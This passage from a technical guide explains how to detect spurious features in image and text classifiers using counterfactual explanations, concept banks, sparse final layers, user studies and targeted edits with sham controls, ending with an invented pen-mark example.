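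The developer therefore also needs counterfactuals for inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently. In these inputs the spurious feature usually agrees with the label, and an explainer can show that removing it flips the prediction. Explaining inputs from both classes also helps. If counterfactuals towards "smiling" make a watermark bolder, counterfactuals away from "smiling" should make it fainter.

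A random sample will contain few inputs from rare groups, so it makes sense to oversample groups that the metadata identifies, such as images from one scanner or patients in one age band. Cohen and colleagues go further and explain a classifier's positive predictions across a whole dataset, because a spurious correlation may affect only a few images in which rare features occur together.

As a rough guide to how many inputs to use, suppose a spurious change would show up in the counterfactuals of 5% of inputs. Then 59 randomly chosen inputs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 124 give the same chance of seeing it at least three times.

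One counterfactual per input is too few, since one feature can mask another. Delzer and Bender want a set of counterfactuals for each sample that together reveal every feature the model relies on. In practice, an explainer such as SCE may be able to produce only two. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative image for an audit is one that is close to the original and that the classifier assigns to the target class, even if a more realistic one exists.

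### From a repeated change to a hypothesis

For each counterfactual, the developer should log the input's label and any known group, the target class, the outputs before and after, every visible change, and the teacher's judgement of whether the task feature changed. Descriptions of the changes have to be specific enough to count and later edit, such as "watermark more opaque" rather than "corner looks different". The developer should also log changes that moved the output without flipping the prediction, since they can reveal a shortcut too.

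Naming a change can take expertise. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes, and had dermatologists describe the generated changes in medical terms.

A change that recurs across counterfactuals is, on its own, weak evidence that the classifier relies on that feature, because explainers have their own biases. The dark patches that ACE added to women's chins might have come from its diffusion model. One control is to run the same explainer, on the same images, for a second classifier whose training data lacked the suspected correlation. If the change appears equally often for both classifiers, it probably comes from the explainer.

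A recurring change becomes a hypothesis once it appears more often than in the control and someone can describe it well enough to edit it deliberately. Two or three appearances may be enough, because a targeted edit will quickly rule out a false alarm, while a shortcut that nobody records will stay in the model.

### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the visual inspection with a list of concepts. Their method, CCE, takes a misclassified image and finds which concepts to add or remove for the model to classify it correctly. In their opening example, a model misclassifies a zebra as an African hunting dog, and the explanation is that the image needs more "stripes".

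The developer first builds a concept bank. For everyday photographs, Abid and colleagues chose 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. For each concept, they collected 100 images that show it and 100 that don't. They ran these images through the network up to the layer just below the output, which represents each image as a vector, and trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to separate the two sets. The concept vector $c_i$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They discarded any concept whose classifier scored below 70% on held-out images, which left 168.

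Different concepts spread over different distances in this space, so CCE makes them comparable by multiplying each $c_i$ by $d_i^{\max}$, the greatest distance from the boundary among the images used to learn the concept. Adding one unit of the scaled redness vector $\tilde{c}_i$ then means adding as much redness as the reddest of those images had.

Write $b(x)$ for the vector that the lower part of the network computes from image $x$, $t$ for the remaining layers, $y$ for the correct label, and $\tilde{C}$ for the scaled concept vectors stacked into a matrix. CCE looks for a weight $w_i$ for each concept:

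$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}_{CE}\bigl(y,\; t(b(x) + w\tilde{C})\bigr) + \alpha |w|_1 + \beta |w|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\min} \le w \le w^{\max}$$

The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ falls as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. The other two terms penalise large weights. The first of these two also pushes most weights to zero, so the explanation involves only a few concepts.

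The bounds stop CCE from adding a concept that the image already contains, or more of a concept than is realistic. With $\phi_i$ for the intercept of the concept's linear classifier, the upper bound is

$$w_i^{\max} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c_i \cdot b(x) + \phi_i > 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{d_i^{\max} - c_i \cdot b(x) - \phi_i}{d_i^{\max}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the snowiest image lies 4 units on the snow side of the boundary and the image in question lies 2 units on the other side. The weight for snow can then rise to $(4+2)/4 = 1.5$. The lower bound limits how far concepts can be removed in the same way. CCE finds the weights by gradient descent, clipping them to their bounds after every step. The whole search takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on an ordinary processor.

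Adding a concept with a large positive weight would help to correct the mistake, as would removing one with a large negative weight. The developer has to judge whether the concept should matter. For example, a model should use stripes to recognise a zebra, but it should not use snow to recognise a dog.

One misclassified image can be enough to reveal a spurious feature because the layers in $t$ are the same for every input. If the model has learned to treat snow as evidence for dogs, adding snow to the vector of any dog image without snow will raise the score for "dog". The image determines where the search starts and which concepts the bounds allow.

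### Testing CCE with planted correlations

Abid and colleagues trained 20 models, each on 750 images, to distinguish cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each training set, one animal always appeared with the same irrelevant thing, such as dogs with snow or cats with keyboards. The dog-and-snow model classified 76% of test images correctly when snow was present and 12% when it was absent.

For every model, they ran CCE on 50 misclassified images that lacked the planted concept. On average, CCE ranked the planted concept among its top three for 95% of the images. Adding one concept at a time instead of optimising them jointly achieved 91%, compared with 73% for CoCoX, an earlier concept-based method, and 2% for picking three concepts at random. CCE's lowest figures were 70% for dogs with grass and 76% for dogs with sand.

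The bounds mattered when a class had two planted concepts. Abid and colleagues trained a model on images in which dogs always appeared with either water or a bed. When the model misclassified a dog that was already in water, the one-at-a-time version still suggested adding water. With the bounds, the score for water dropped.

They also ran CCE on a control model without a planted correlation. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the concept never reached the top three. But water reached the top three for 66% of the birds, and horses for 50% of the dogs. Perhaps pre-training on ImageNet had already linked birds with water. In any case, a developer who saw "water" for one bird would not know whether the correlation came from the training set.

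This test favours the method in one respect. Abid and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a pre-trained network and learned their concept vectors in the layer just below, so the planted dependence was a linear function of the same activations that the concept vectors describe. A shortcut learned in earlier layers might be harder to express this way. However, CCE did work with imperfect correlations, identifying the concept in most scenarios even when only about 20% of the training images contained it. A batch version, which fits one set of weights to many mistakes at once, also worked across different strengths of correlation.

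The concept bank limits what CCE can find. Abid and colleagues repeated the experiments after removing the planted concept from the bank, and say that the remaining suggestions almost always hint at it. Without "bed", the top suggestions for dogs were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, which do hint at a bed. But without "snow" they were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight, and without "building" the top suggestions for elephants were horse, cow, pedestal, car and bucket. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have trouble guessing snow or buildings from those lists.

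### Two medical uses of CCE

The medical applications used models without a planted feature. The first model classified photographs of skin into 114 conditions with only 20% accuracy, in line with an earlier study of the same dataset. Abid and colleagues added eight clinical concepts to the bank, including dark skin, skin hair, blur and zoom.

For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate ones and 24 of dark ones. In the test set, the model misclassified 24 images of the condition on dark skin. For 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative weights, so making the skin lighter would have helped. This fits the shortage of dark skin in the training data. The evidence would be stronger with the same count for a condition with many dark-skinned patients, since a model with 20% accuracy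 makes mistakes on all skin tones. For other images, CCE identified blur, too little zoom and too much hair, which a dermatologist considered plausible.

CCE sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan" for skin images. Abid and colleagues suspect that the vectors for these concepts resemble a skin texture missing from the concept bank, and say that a practitioner can easily discard such suggestions. Discarding them is reasonable when explaining a single mistake but riskier in an open search, because a feature nobody suspected may first appear as a suggestion that makes no sense.

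The other model detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its training images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and showed patients only from the front or back. Abid and colleagues tested it on images from Stanford, which include side views. For each of 150 side views that the model had misclassified, "lateral view" had the most negative weight.

That result is correct, but CCE found a gap in the training data, not quite a spurious feature. The training data had no side views, so the model could not have learned to associate them with a diagnosis. CCE could find the gap because the researchers, who knew about it, had put "lateral view" in the bank.

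### Counterfactual alignment

Counterfactual alignment, Cohen and colleagues' method, uses other classifiers to identify what a counterfactual changed. The explainer creates a counterfactual for one classifier, the base classifier, and the developer feeds it to classifiers for other attributes. If a counterfactual that removes a smile also lowers the output of a classifier for arched eyebrows, the smile and eyebrow classifiers share a feature.

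To make the counterfactual, Cohen and colleagues encode an image as a code $z_0$ and move the code against the gradient of the base classifier $f_b$:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda \frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

Here $D$ is the decoder. They increase $\lambda$ until the classifier's output has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. Write $\Delta f$ for a classifier's output on the decoded counterfactual minus its output on the decoded original. The relative change for another classifier $f_1$ is then

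$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b}$$

If the base output falls by 0.6 and the other output by 0.3, the relative change is 0.5. A value near 1 means the two outputs changed by about the same amount in the same direction, 0 means the other output did not change, and −1 means it changed by the same amount in the opposite direction. Both changes are measured from the decoded version of the original image rather than from the photograph, so errors the autoencoder makes in decoding both the original and the altered image tend to cancel out. Cohen and colleagues preferred this measure to a correlation because correlations sometimes raised false alarms when the other output had barely changed.

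Cohen and colleagues applied the method to classifiers for 40 facial attributes, with 400 images per attribute. Smiling was aligned with a slightly open mouth and high cheekbones, as one would expect. Pointy noses were aligned with arched eyebrows, which the researchers consider a likely spurious correlation.

The alignments did not always match the correlations in the data. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but their classifiers were only weakly aligned. The classifiers for pointy noses and smiling were strongly aligned, even though those attributes were only weakly correlated in the labels. A developer who looked for shortcuts only among the strongest correlations in the training data would have missed this second pair. Some of these results may have another explanation. The 40 classifiers shared every layer except the last,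 so a change to an image that disturbs the shared layers could change several outputs without visibly altering a feature such as the eyebrows.

To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a biased smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the eyebrow classifier's output to the smile classifier's output. On an example face, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the counterfactual. This shows that the measure responds to a known bias, but the test was easy because they used the same eyebrow classifier to create the bias and to detect it.

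A more realistic test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that mostly match the type of bird. Cohen and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with two designed by other researchers to resist such correlations. GroupDRO minimises the error on the group where the model does worst, and JTT trains a second time with more emphasis on the examples the model first got wrong. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Here it is measured on images in which bird and background mostly disagree.

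| Waterbird classifier | Relative change, water classifier | Relative change, land classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Alignment with the background is lowest for the most accurate classifier and highest for the least accurate one, which supports the measure. The JTT classifier relied on the background more than the ordinary one did, although according to the paper's abstract, JTT reduced this reliance too. With GroupDRO, the relative change was still 0.25. These figures are rough because the autoencoder in this experiment had trouble altering birds.

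Blond hair is a more worrying case because classifiers trained on CelebA are known to use a person's sex to predict it, yet the relative change between an ordinary blond-hair classifier and the classifier for "male" was only −0.052. GroupDRO changed it to 0.025 and raised the AUC from 0.91 to 0.95, so the small figure reflected a real fault. But a developer looking through the 1,560 pairs that 40 attributes produce would probably have overlooked it. Alignment seems more useful for checking a known pair than for ranking unknown ones.

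Cohen and colleagues describe two more ways a developer can be misled. A cow classifier and a chicken classifier may appear aligned because both respond to beaches. Conversely, a cow classifier that relies on beaches may show no alignment with a beach classifier that relies on cows. They suggest using several classifiers for each concept, trained on different datasets, which reduces these errors. The developer still needs a classifier for every attribute the search is to report, but someone who looks at the counterfactual images can notice a feature that has no classifier.

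### Sparse final layers

A developer can inspect the features that a network has learned instead of supplying a list of concepts. Many networks end in a linear layer that takes a weighted sum of internal features, usually too many for a person to read. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) keep the rest of the network and fit a new final layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For an ImageNet classifier, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, compared with 2,048 in the original. In their main comparison, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

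Looking only at the largest weights of the original layer can mislead. Wong and colleagues tested this on a classifier of film-review sentiment. Using only the five features with the largest weights, it achieved 53.1% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while using all the other features it achieved 91.3%. The sparse version achieved 90.4% with its top five features alone.

To find out what an image feature responds to, Wong and colleagues showed annotators images from two classes that activated it strongly. The annotators described any pattern the images shared and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Using two classes helps because images of a single class share many traits, most of them unrelated to the feature. This method identified a chain-link fence as evidence for "ballplayer" and water as evidence for "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues added a fence or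 water to other pictures, the sparse model's predictions changed accordingly, and in some cases so did the original model's.

The sparse layer also makes it easy to compute a counterfactual without generating an image, by setting a single feature to zero and checking whether the prediction changes. Zeroing one feature corrected more than 30% of the sparse model's mistakes on ImageNet. Annotators who saw a picture of what activates that feature recognised the pattern in about 71% of the misclassified images, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

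Wong and colleagues made their most convincing discovery in a text model, where nobody had planted a spurious feature. Other researchers had trained Debiased-BERT, a classifier of toxic comments, not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. In its sparse version, such words no longer counted towards toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words displayed for the features that count against it. When Wong and colleagues appended "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly labelled toxic, 74.4% of the predictions flipped to non-toxic. The debiasing had apparently left the model treating such words as signs that a comment is not toxic.

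The new final layer makes this a slightly different model, so a developer has to check each finding on the original model. With its original final layer, Debiased-BERT classified 62.2% of the same edited comments as non-toxic.

### A planted word in chest X-rays

Counterfactual images need no list of concepts or features, but tests of whether they reveal shortcuts often use a very visible shortcut. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, wrote the word PNEUMONIA in the top left corner of every abnormal chest X-ray in their data and trained a classifier on the result. Their explainer, TraCE, encodes each image as 100 numbers and searches for a counterfactual whose code is close to that of the original image. It also uses the classifier's uncertainty estimates to favor changes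 for which the new prediction is fairly certain.

In the example images, TraCE turned normal X-rays into abnormal ones by changing the top left corner, and abnormal ones into normal ones by removing the word. These changes are easy to notice. But Thiagarajan and colleagues had also trained the autoencoder on the altered images, so it had learned to draw the word. An autoencoder trained only on clean X-rays might not have been able to show the same fault.

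With the unaltered data, TraCE changed mainly the lungs, and they conclude that the classifier had not picked up shortcuts such as scanner-specific features. But a code of 100 numbers may not preserve a small marker at the edge of an X-ray, in which case TraCE could not have changed the marker even if the classifier relied on it.

They did find one dependence they hadn't planted. They generated changes that raised an age predictor's estimate for a healthy patient, then added those changes to a counterfactual that already looked abnormal. Averaged over 500 patients, the predicted probability of abnormality rose by 0.09. The equivalent changes for sex had no apparent effect. Age may be a legitimate clue to disease, so a doctor would need to assess this result before anyone treats it as a fault.

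*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) still planted the spurious feature. It trained classifiers to detect effusion, fluid around the lungs, while varying how strongly effusion correlated with the view (the direction of the X-ray), using ten strengths from 0.50 to 0.95. It then generated a version of each test image with the view changed. As the correlation grew stronger, the AUC on these edited images fell towards chance, while the AUC on the originals declined more gradually. Such an audit can measure how much a classifier depends on the view, but the researchers had to know to change the view.

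### What COVID-19 classifiers used

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the more than 112,000 negative ones came from the NIH, so any systematic difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

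The networks lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks and stricter labels, but neither eliminated the drop. They then made heatmaps, which often highlighted the lungs, as they should. The heatmaps also highlighted arrows, the shoulders, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

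Heatmaps alone can't settle whether a model relies on a spurious feature. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a later comparison of COVID-19 models, found heatmaps that highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations, but could conclude only that this possibly represented a shortcut. To go beyond heatmaps, DeGrave and colleagues also trained a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that convert images of one kind into another and back, to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. The CycleGAN changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

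The CycleGAN was trained on the data without guidance from the classifiers, so its images showed what a classifier could use rather than what these classifiers did use. DeGrave and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the converted images to their classifiers, which reliably predicted the new class. The changes together were therefore enough to flip the predictions, but this test doesn't show whether the lungs or the markers were responsible.

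To separate them, DeGrave and colleagues edited individual features. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. Only four of the 1,000 random swaps had a larger effect. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that the classifiers could respond strongly to such features but not how often they did.

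The markers were not a complete surprise, because an earlier study had found that pneumonia classifiers could use text on X-rays. The shoulders are a better example of an open search, because DeGrave and colleagues formed a testable hypothesis only after noticing them in the heatmaps and comparing their position in the two sets of images.

Testing the classifiers at other hospitals would not have exposed every shortcut. The difference in patient positioning also existed in the Valencian data, so a classifier could use it and still score well there. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at new hospitals, and either could serve as a shortcut wherever it correlated with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

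## Whether people can spot bias from counterfactuals

In most of the searches above, the researchers inspected the counterfactuals themselves, and they often knew what to look for because they had planted it. A developer looking for an unknown fault doesn't have that advantage. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 31% of papers on counterfactual explanations included any user evaluation, and only 7% tested one method against another. Many existing evaluations don't measure whether people can find faults. For example, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied which counterfactuals 41 people preferred when considering credit applications over two days.

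### An experiment with invented animals

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) directly tested whether counterfactuals help people find biases. Its dataset, Two4Two, shows two kinds of abstract animal, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards along the spine in a "Peeky" and outwards in a "Stretchy". Leg position is the task feature and runs from 0 to 1. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely, so a classifier can benefit from using other clues.

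Sixt and colleagues planted two such clues, colour and block shape. Within the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped where the legs did not. Outside that range, colour gradually became random, which makes the bias hard to see. Block shape differed between the classes in the clear cases, where Stretchies mostly had round blocks and Peekies mostly had cubic ones. In the ambiguous range, shape was random and gave a classifier no extra information. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

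They then edited one feature at a time to find out what their classifier had learned. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1% and shape 3.9%. Bending the animal flipped 3.6%, so the flip rate alone would barely have separated this irrelevant feature from shape, which was a planted clue. However, bending pushed the output in random directions, while changes in colour and shape pushed it in a fairly consistent direction.

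Participants saw 50 images in one of three forms:

- Sorted images: ordinary images in five columns, from those the classifier was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. This was the baseline, and it needs nothing but the model's outputs.
- Counterfactuals: rows in which one animal gradually changes from one class to the other. The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into an image exactly, so no separate decoder could lose a feature.
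- Concepts: example images with highlighted regions, for five patterns that an algorithm had extracted from the network's activations.

Participants watched tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would get 50% right. A first study with 50 people used only the sorted images, to check that the task left room for improvement. The main study had 240 people, divided equally among the three forms. Sixt and colleagues removed participants who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers, which left 43 in the first study and 192 in the main study. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

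| Feature | Correct answer | First study, sorted images | Main study, sorted images | Main study, counterfactuals | Main study, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 86.0 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | relevant | 48.8 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | relevant | 74.4 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | irrelevant | 86.0 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | irrelevant | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
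| All five | | 73.4 | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Sixt and colleagues had predicted that counterfactuals would work better than the sorted images, but the overall difference of 3.7 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). People shown concepts did worse than guessing on every feature, partly because they expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time.

The colour row matters most for debugging because colour was the stronger of the two biases and the harder one to see. Counterfactuals raised its detection rate from 59.2% to 82.3%. They also led more people to think, wrongly, that the background mattered (21%, compared with 4% of those who saw sorted images). Both differences were significant, but Sixt and colleagues had not pre-registered the comparisons for single features.

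The false alarms arose because the counterfactuals did change the background slightly. A second network, trained to estimate each feature's value, showed an average change of 0.045 in the background, compared with 0.662 in leg position. Of the 21 participants who mentioned seeing the background change, 12 took it as evidence that the background mattered, and the other nine decided that the change was too slight. The size of a change was also an unreliable guide to a feature's importance, because the counterfactuals changed shape (0.624) more than colour (0.440), although the classifier relied more on colour.

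The written answers suggest another source of error. Some participants expected a relevant feature to fit every image, so they ruled out colour when they saw blue Stretchies as well as blue Peekies. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others asked whether Peekies were blue more often than Stretchies, which let them allow for exceptions.

The questions named all five features, which made the task easier than an open search. Someone looking at chest X-rays has to think of the shoulders before judging whether they matter. But the participants were lay people who had first seen these animals a few minutes earlier, and a radiologist may do better with X-rays.

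### When nobody says what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, varied whether people knew that a fault was possible. They tested SmoothGrad, which produces heatmaps; TCAV, which scores how much a class depends on predefined concepts; and a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The study did not test counterfactuals, so its results apply to them only by analogy.

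Adebayo and colleagues' faulty models each relied on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm this, the team added the signal to images that lacked it, and called a model spurious only if more than 85% of its predictions then switched to the class associated with that signal. In sound models, fewer than 10% switched.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings:

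| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, but no group rejected it. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. The warning did not help people who saw only predictions, and it lowered the sound model's rating by one point in two of the four groups.

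The analogy with counterfactuals is weakest for images that lack the spurious signal. A heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't there, and Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations of such images gave little sign that the model relied on the tag. A counterfactual explainer can add the tag, as in the smile example, where the watermark became bolder, but the reviewer still has to notice the change and realise that it matters. A background blur, which was hard to detect with the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, might also be easy to overlook in a counterfactual.

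### Rules without counts

Summaries of counterfactuals can also mislead people. In *GLOBE-CE*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) tested two methods that describe in a few rules what a whole group of rejected people would have to change to be accepted. The older method, AReS, gives if-then rules. Their own method, GLOBE-CE, also shows what share of the people each rule covers. Participants had to decide whether one group had to make harder changes than another. This is a different fault from reliance on a spurious feature, but a reviewer has to draw a similar inference.

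In the first model, men were worse off on average, although the rules looked harsher on women. Of the rejected women, 90% needed only healthcare, at a cost of 1, while 90% of the rejected men needed a job and property, at a cost of 2. One could see that men were worse off only by knowing how many people each rule applied to.

Ley and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning. Seven failed a comprehension question, and the analysis used eight people for each of two methods, AReS and GLOBE-CE. Seven AReS users said that the first model was biased, but none described the bias correctly. Seven GLOBE-CE users also said it was biased, and all seven described the bias correctly. The second model disadvantaged a group defined by foreign-worker status. Four GLOBE-CE users described this bias correctly, while no AReS users did.

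The counts probably helped with the first model, since the answer depended on them. The study does not isolate their effect, because the two methods also produce different rules and costs. Ley and colleagues attribute the second result to AReS overstating the costs. With eight people per method, the percentages are weak evidence. But if the study had asked only "Is there a bias?", the two methods would have scored equally on the first model.

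### Noticing a fault and feeling informed

Two studies from 2026 tested whether people noticed a bias. One also asked participants how much they trusted the model, and the other asked how well they felt they had understood. Neither study showed participants counterfactual pairs, but both suggest ways a review could go wrong.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. All this added information was correct, but none of it helped to reveal the rule. Of the 28 people who saw only the candidates and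 predictions, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, and the share was lower in both other groups. Those who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. Nobody described the rule fully. Two profiles that differed only in race but had opposite predictions would have shown part of it directly.

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. One of its four fairness measures was the flip rate after switching a sensitive attribute such as gender. Of 70 participants, half of them human resources employees and half job seekers, only 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice, even though the dashboard displayed each group's scores. Time spent on the task predicted success, but participants' own sense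 of having understood did not. That sense was more closely related to their familiarity with graphs, statistics and fairness measures than to their test scores. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

### Organising a review

These studies tested some parts of a sensible review directly. The rest of the advice below is inference from their results.

A review should include the sorted images, which take almost no effort to produce and worked about as well overall as counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues tested the two as alternatives, so the benefit of combining them is an inference, but the errors people made with each were complementary. A reviewer who sees the background shift slightly in a counterfactual can check in the sorted images whether the background varies with the model's output.

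Reviewers should also see many pairs, with a count of how often each change occurs. None of these studies varied the number of pairs, so this advice is based on the people who dismissed a real bias after seeing a few blue Stretchies, and on the AReS users who had rules without counts. But reviewers' attention is limited. Sixt and colleagues found this in pilot studies and settled on 50 images. Correll and colleagues' results suggest showing more pairs and leaving out accuracy figures and other statistics unrelated to the fault.

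Direct evidence supports telling reviewers what kinds of fault occur. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 people judge loan applications with the help of a model biased against women. Some participants saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The chart helped them recognise the unfairness when the model used gender itself, but not when it used attendance at a women's college as a proxy. Recognition improved once participants were told about the bias and the link between college and gender. Those who had the chart improved even if they were told only about the bias and that models can use proxies, with postcode and race as the example. A general warning can therefore help reviewers when nobody knows the specific fault. Judging by Adebayo and colleagues' ratings, however, warned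 reviewers may also become more suspicious of sound models. A warning might also narrow the search to the faults it mentions. Reviewers could describe the changes freely before being warned, though no study here tested that order.

It is common to have two people judge each pair independently, but these studies did not test whether this finds more faults. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists independently marked the features of original and counterfactual tissue images on a preset checklist. By a rough estimate from the Two4Two figures, two reviewers would both miss the colour bias only 3% of the time if each finds it 82.3% of the time and their errors are unrelated. But the chance of a false alarm about the background would rise from 21% with one reviewer to 38% with two. Real reviewers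 look at the same images and probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. In an open search it makes sense to keep any feature that either reviewer names, because a targeted edit can rule out the false alarms.

Finally, the models under review should include some without a planted fault, and the reviewers should not know which ones they are. Because Adebayo and colleagues included sound models, they could see that the training-image ranking earned a rating of 3 whether the model was sound or faulty. Both of Ley and colleagues' models were biased, so their study cannot show how often GLOBE-CE users would see a bias where none exists. A few models with a known fault are just as useful for measuring how many faults the reviewers miss. In either case, the reviewers should name the feature and say which way it pushes the prediction. An overall verdict is a poor substitute,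 because in Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

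## Testing a suspected feature by editing it

Some of the suspicions that come from reviewing counterfactuals are false, like the one about the background in the Two4Two study. A targeted edit tests one suspicion at a time. Most of the work is making sure that the model's output changed because of the suspected feature and not because of something else about the edit.

### The procedure

1. Choose inputs that have the feature and inputs that lack it, from every class and outside the training data.
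2. Remove the feature where it is present and add it where it is absent.
3. Confirm the edit. A detector, or a person who doesn't know its purpose, checks that the feature has changed and the task feature has not.
4. Make a sham edit of each input, using the same tool to alter an area of equal size that contains neither the suspected feature nor the task feature.
5. Run the model on all three versions. Compute the paired shift and the flip rate for the real edit and for the sham, with intervals.

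Subtracting the sham's paired shift from that of the real edit gives the net shift. Write $\tilde{x}_i$ for the input after the real edit and $x_i^{\circ}$ for the same input after the sham edit. The output on the original cancels out:

$$\text{net shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_i) - f(x_i^{\circ})\bigr)$$

If $s$ is the standard deviation of these $n$ differences, the 95% interval is the net shift plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. This assumes the inputs are independent. If some patients contribute several images, the developer should first average the differences within each patient and use the number of patients as $n$.

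The same steps work for text, although a rewritten sentence rarely changes only one thing, so the calculation needs a correction.

### An invented example with pen marks

Surgeons sometimes draw on the skin next to a lesion. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites an earlier study in which such markings led a model to rate several harmless moles as more suspicious. The numbers below are invented.

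A developer has 200 skin images, each with a pen mark, and a classifier that predicts the probability of malignancy. An inpainting program, which fills a hole in an image with plausible content, replaces the mark with skin. For the sham edit, the program replaces an area of bare skin of the same size, at a similar distance from the lesion, with newly generated skin.

| | Original | Pen mark removed | Sham edit |
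|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted probability | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Paired shift | | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Predictions that flip | | 46 | 4 |

The net shift is −0.20. With a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is $0.40/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.028$, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to −0.14.

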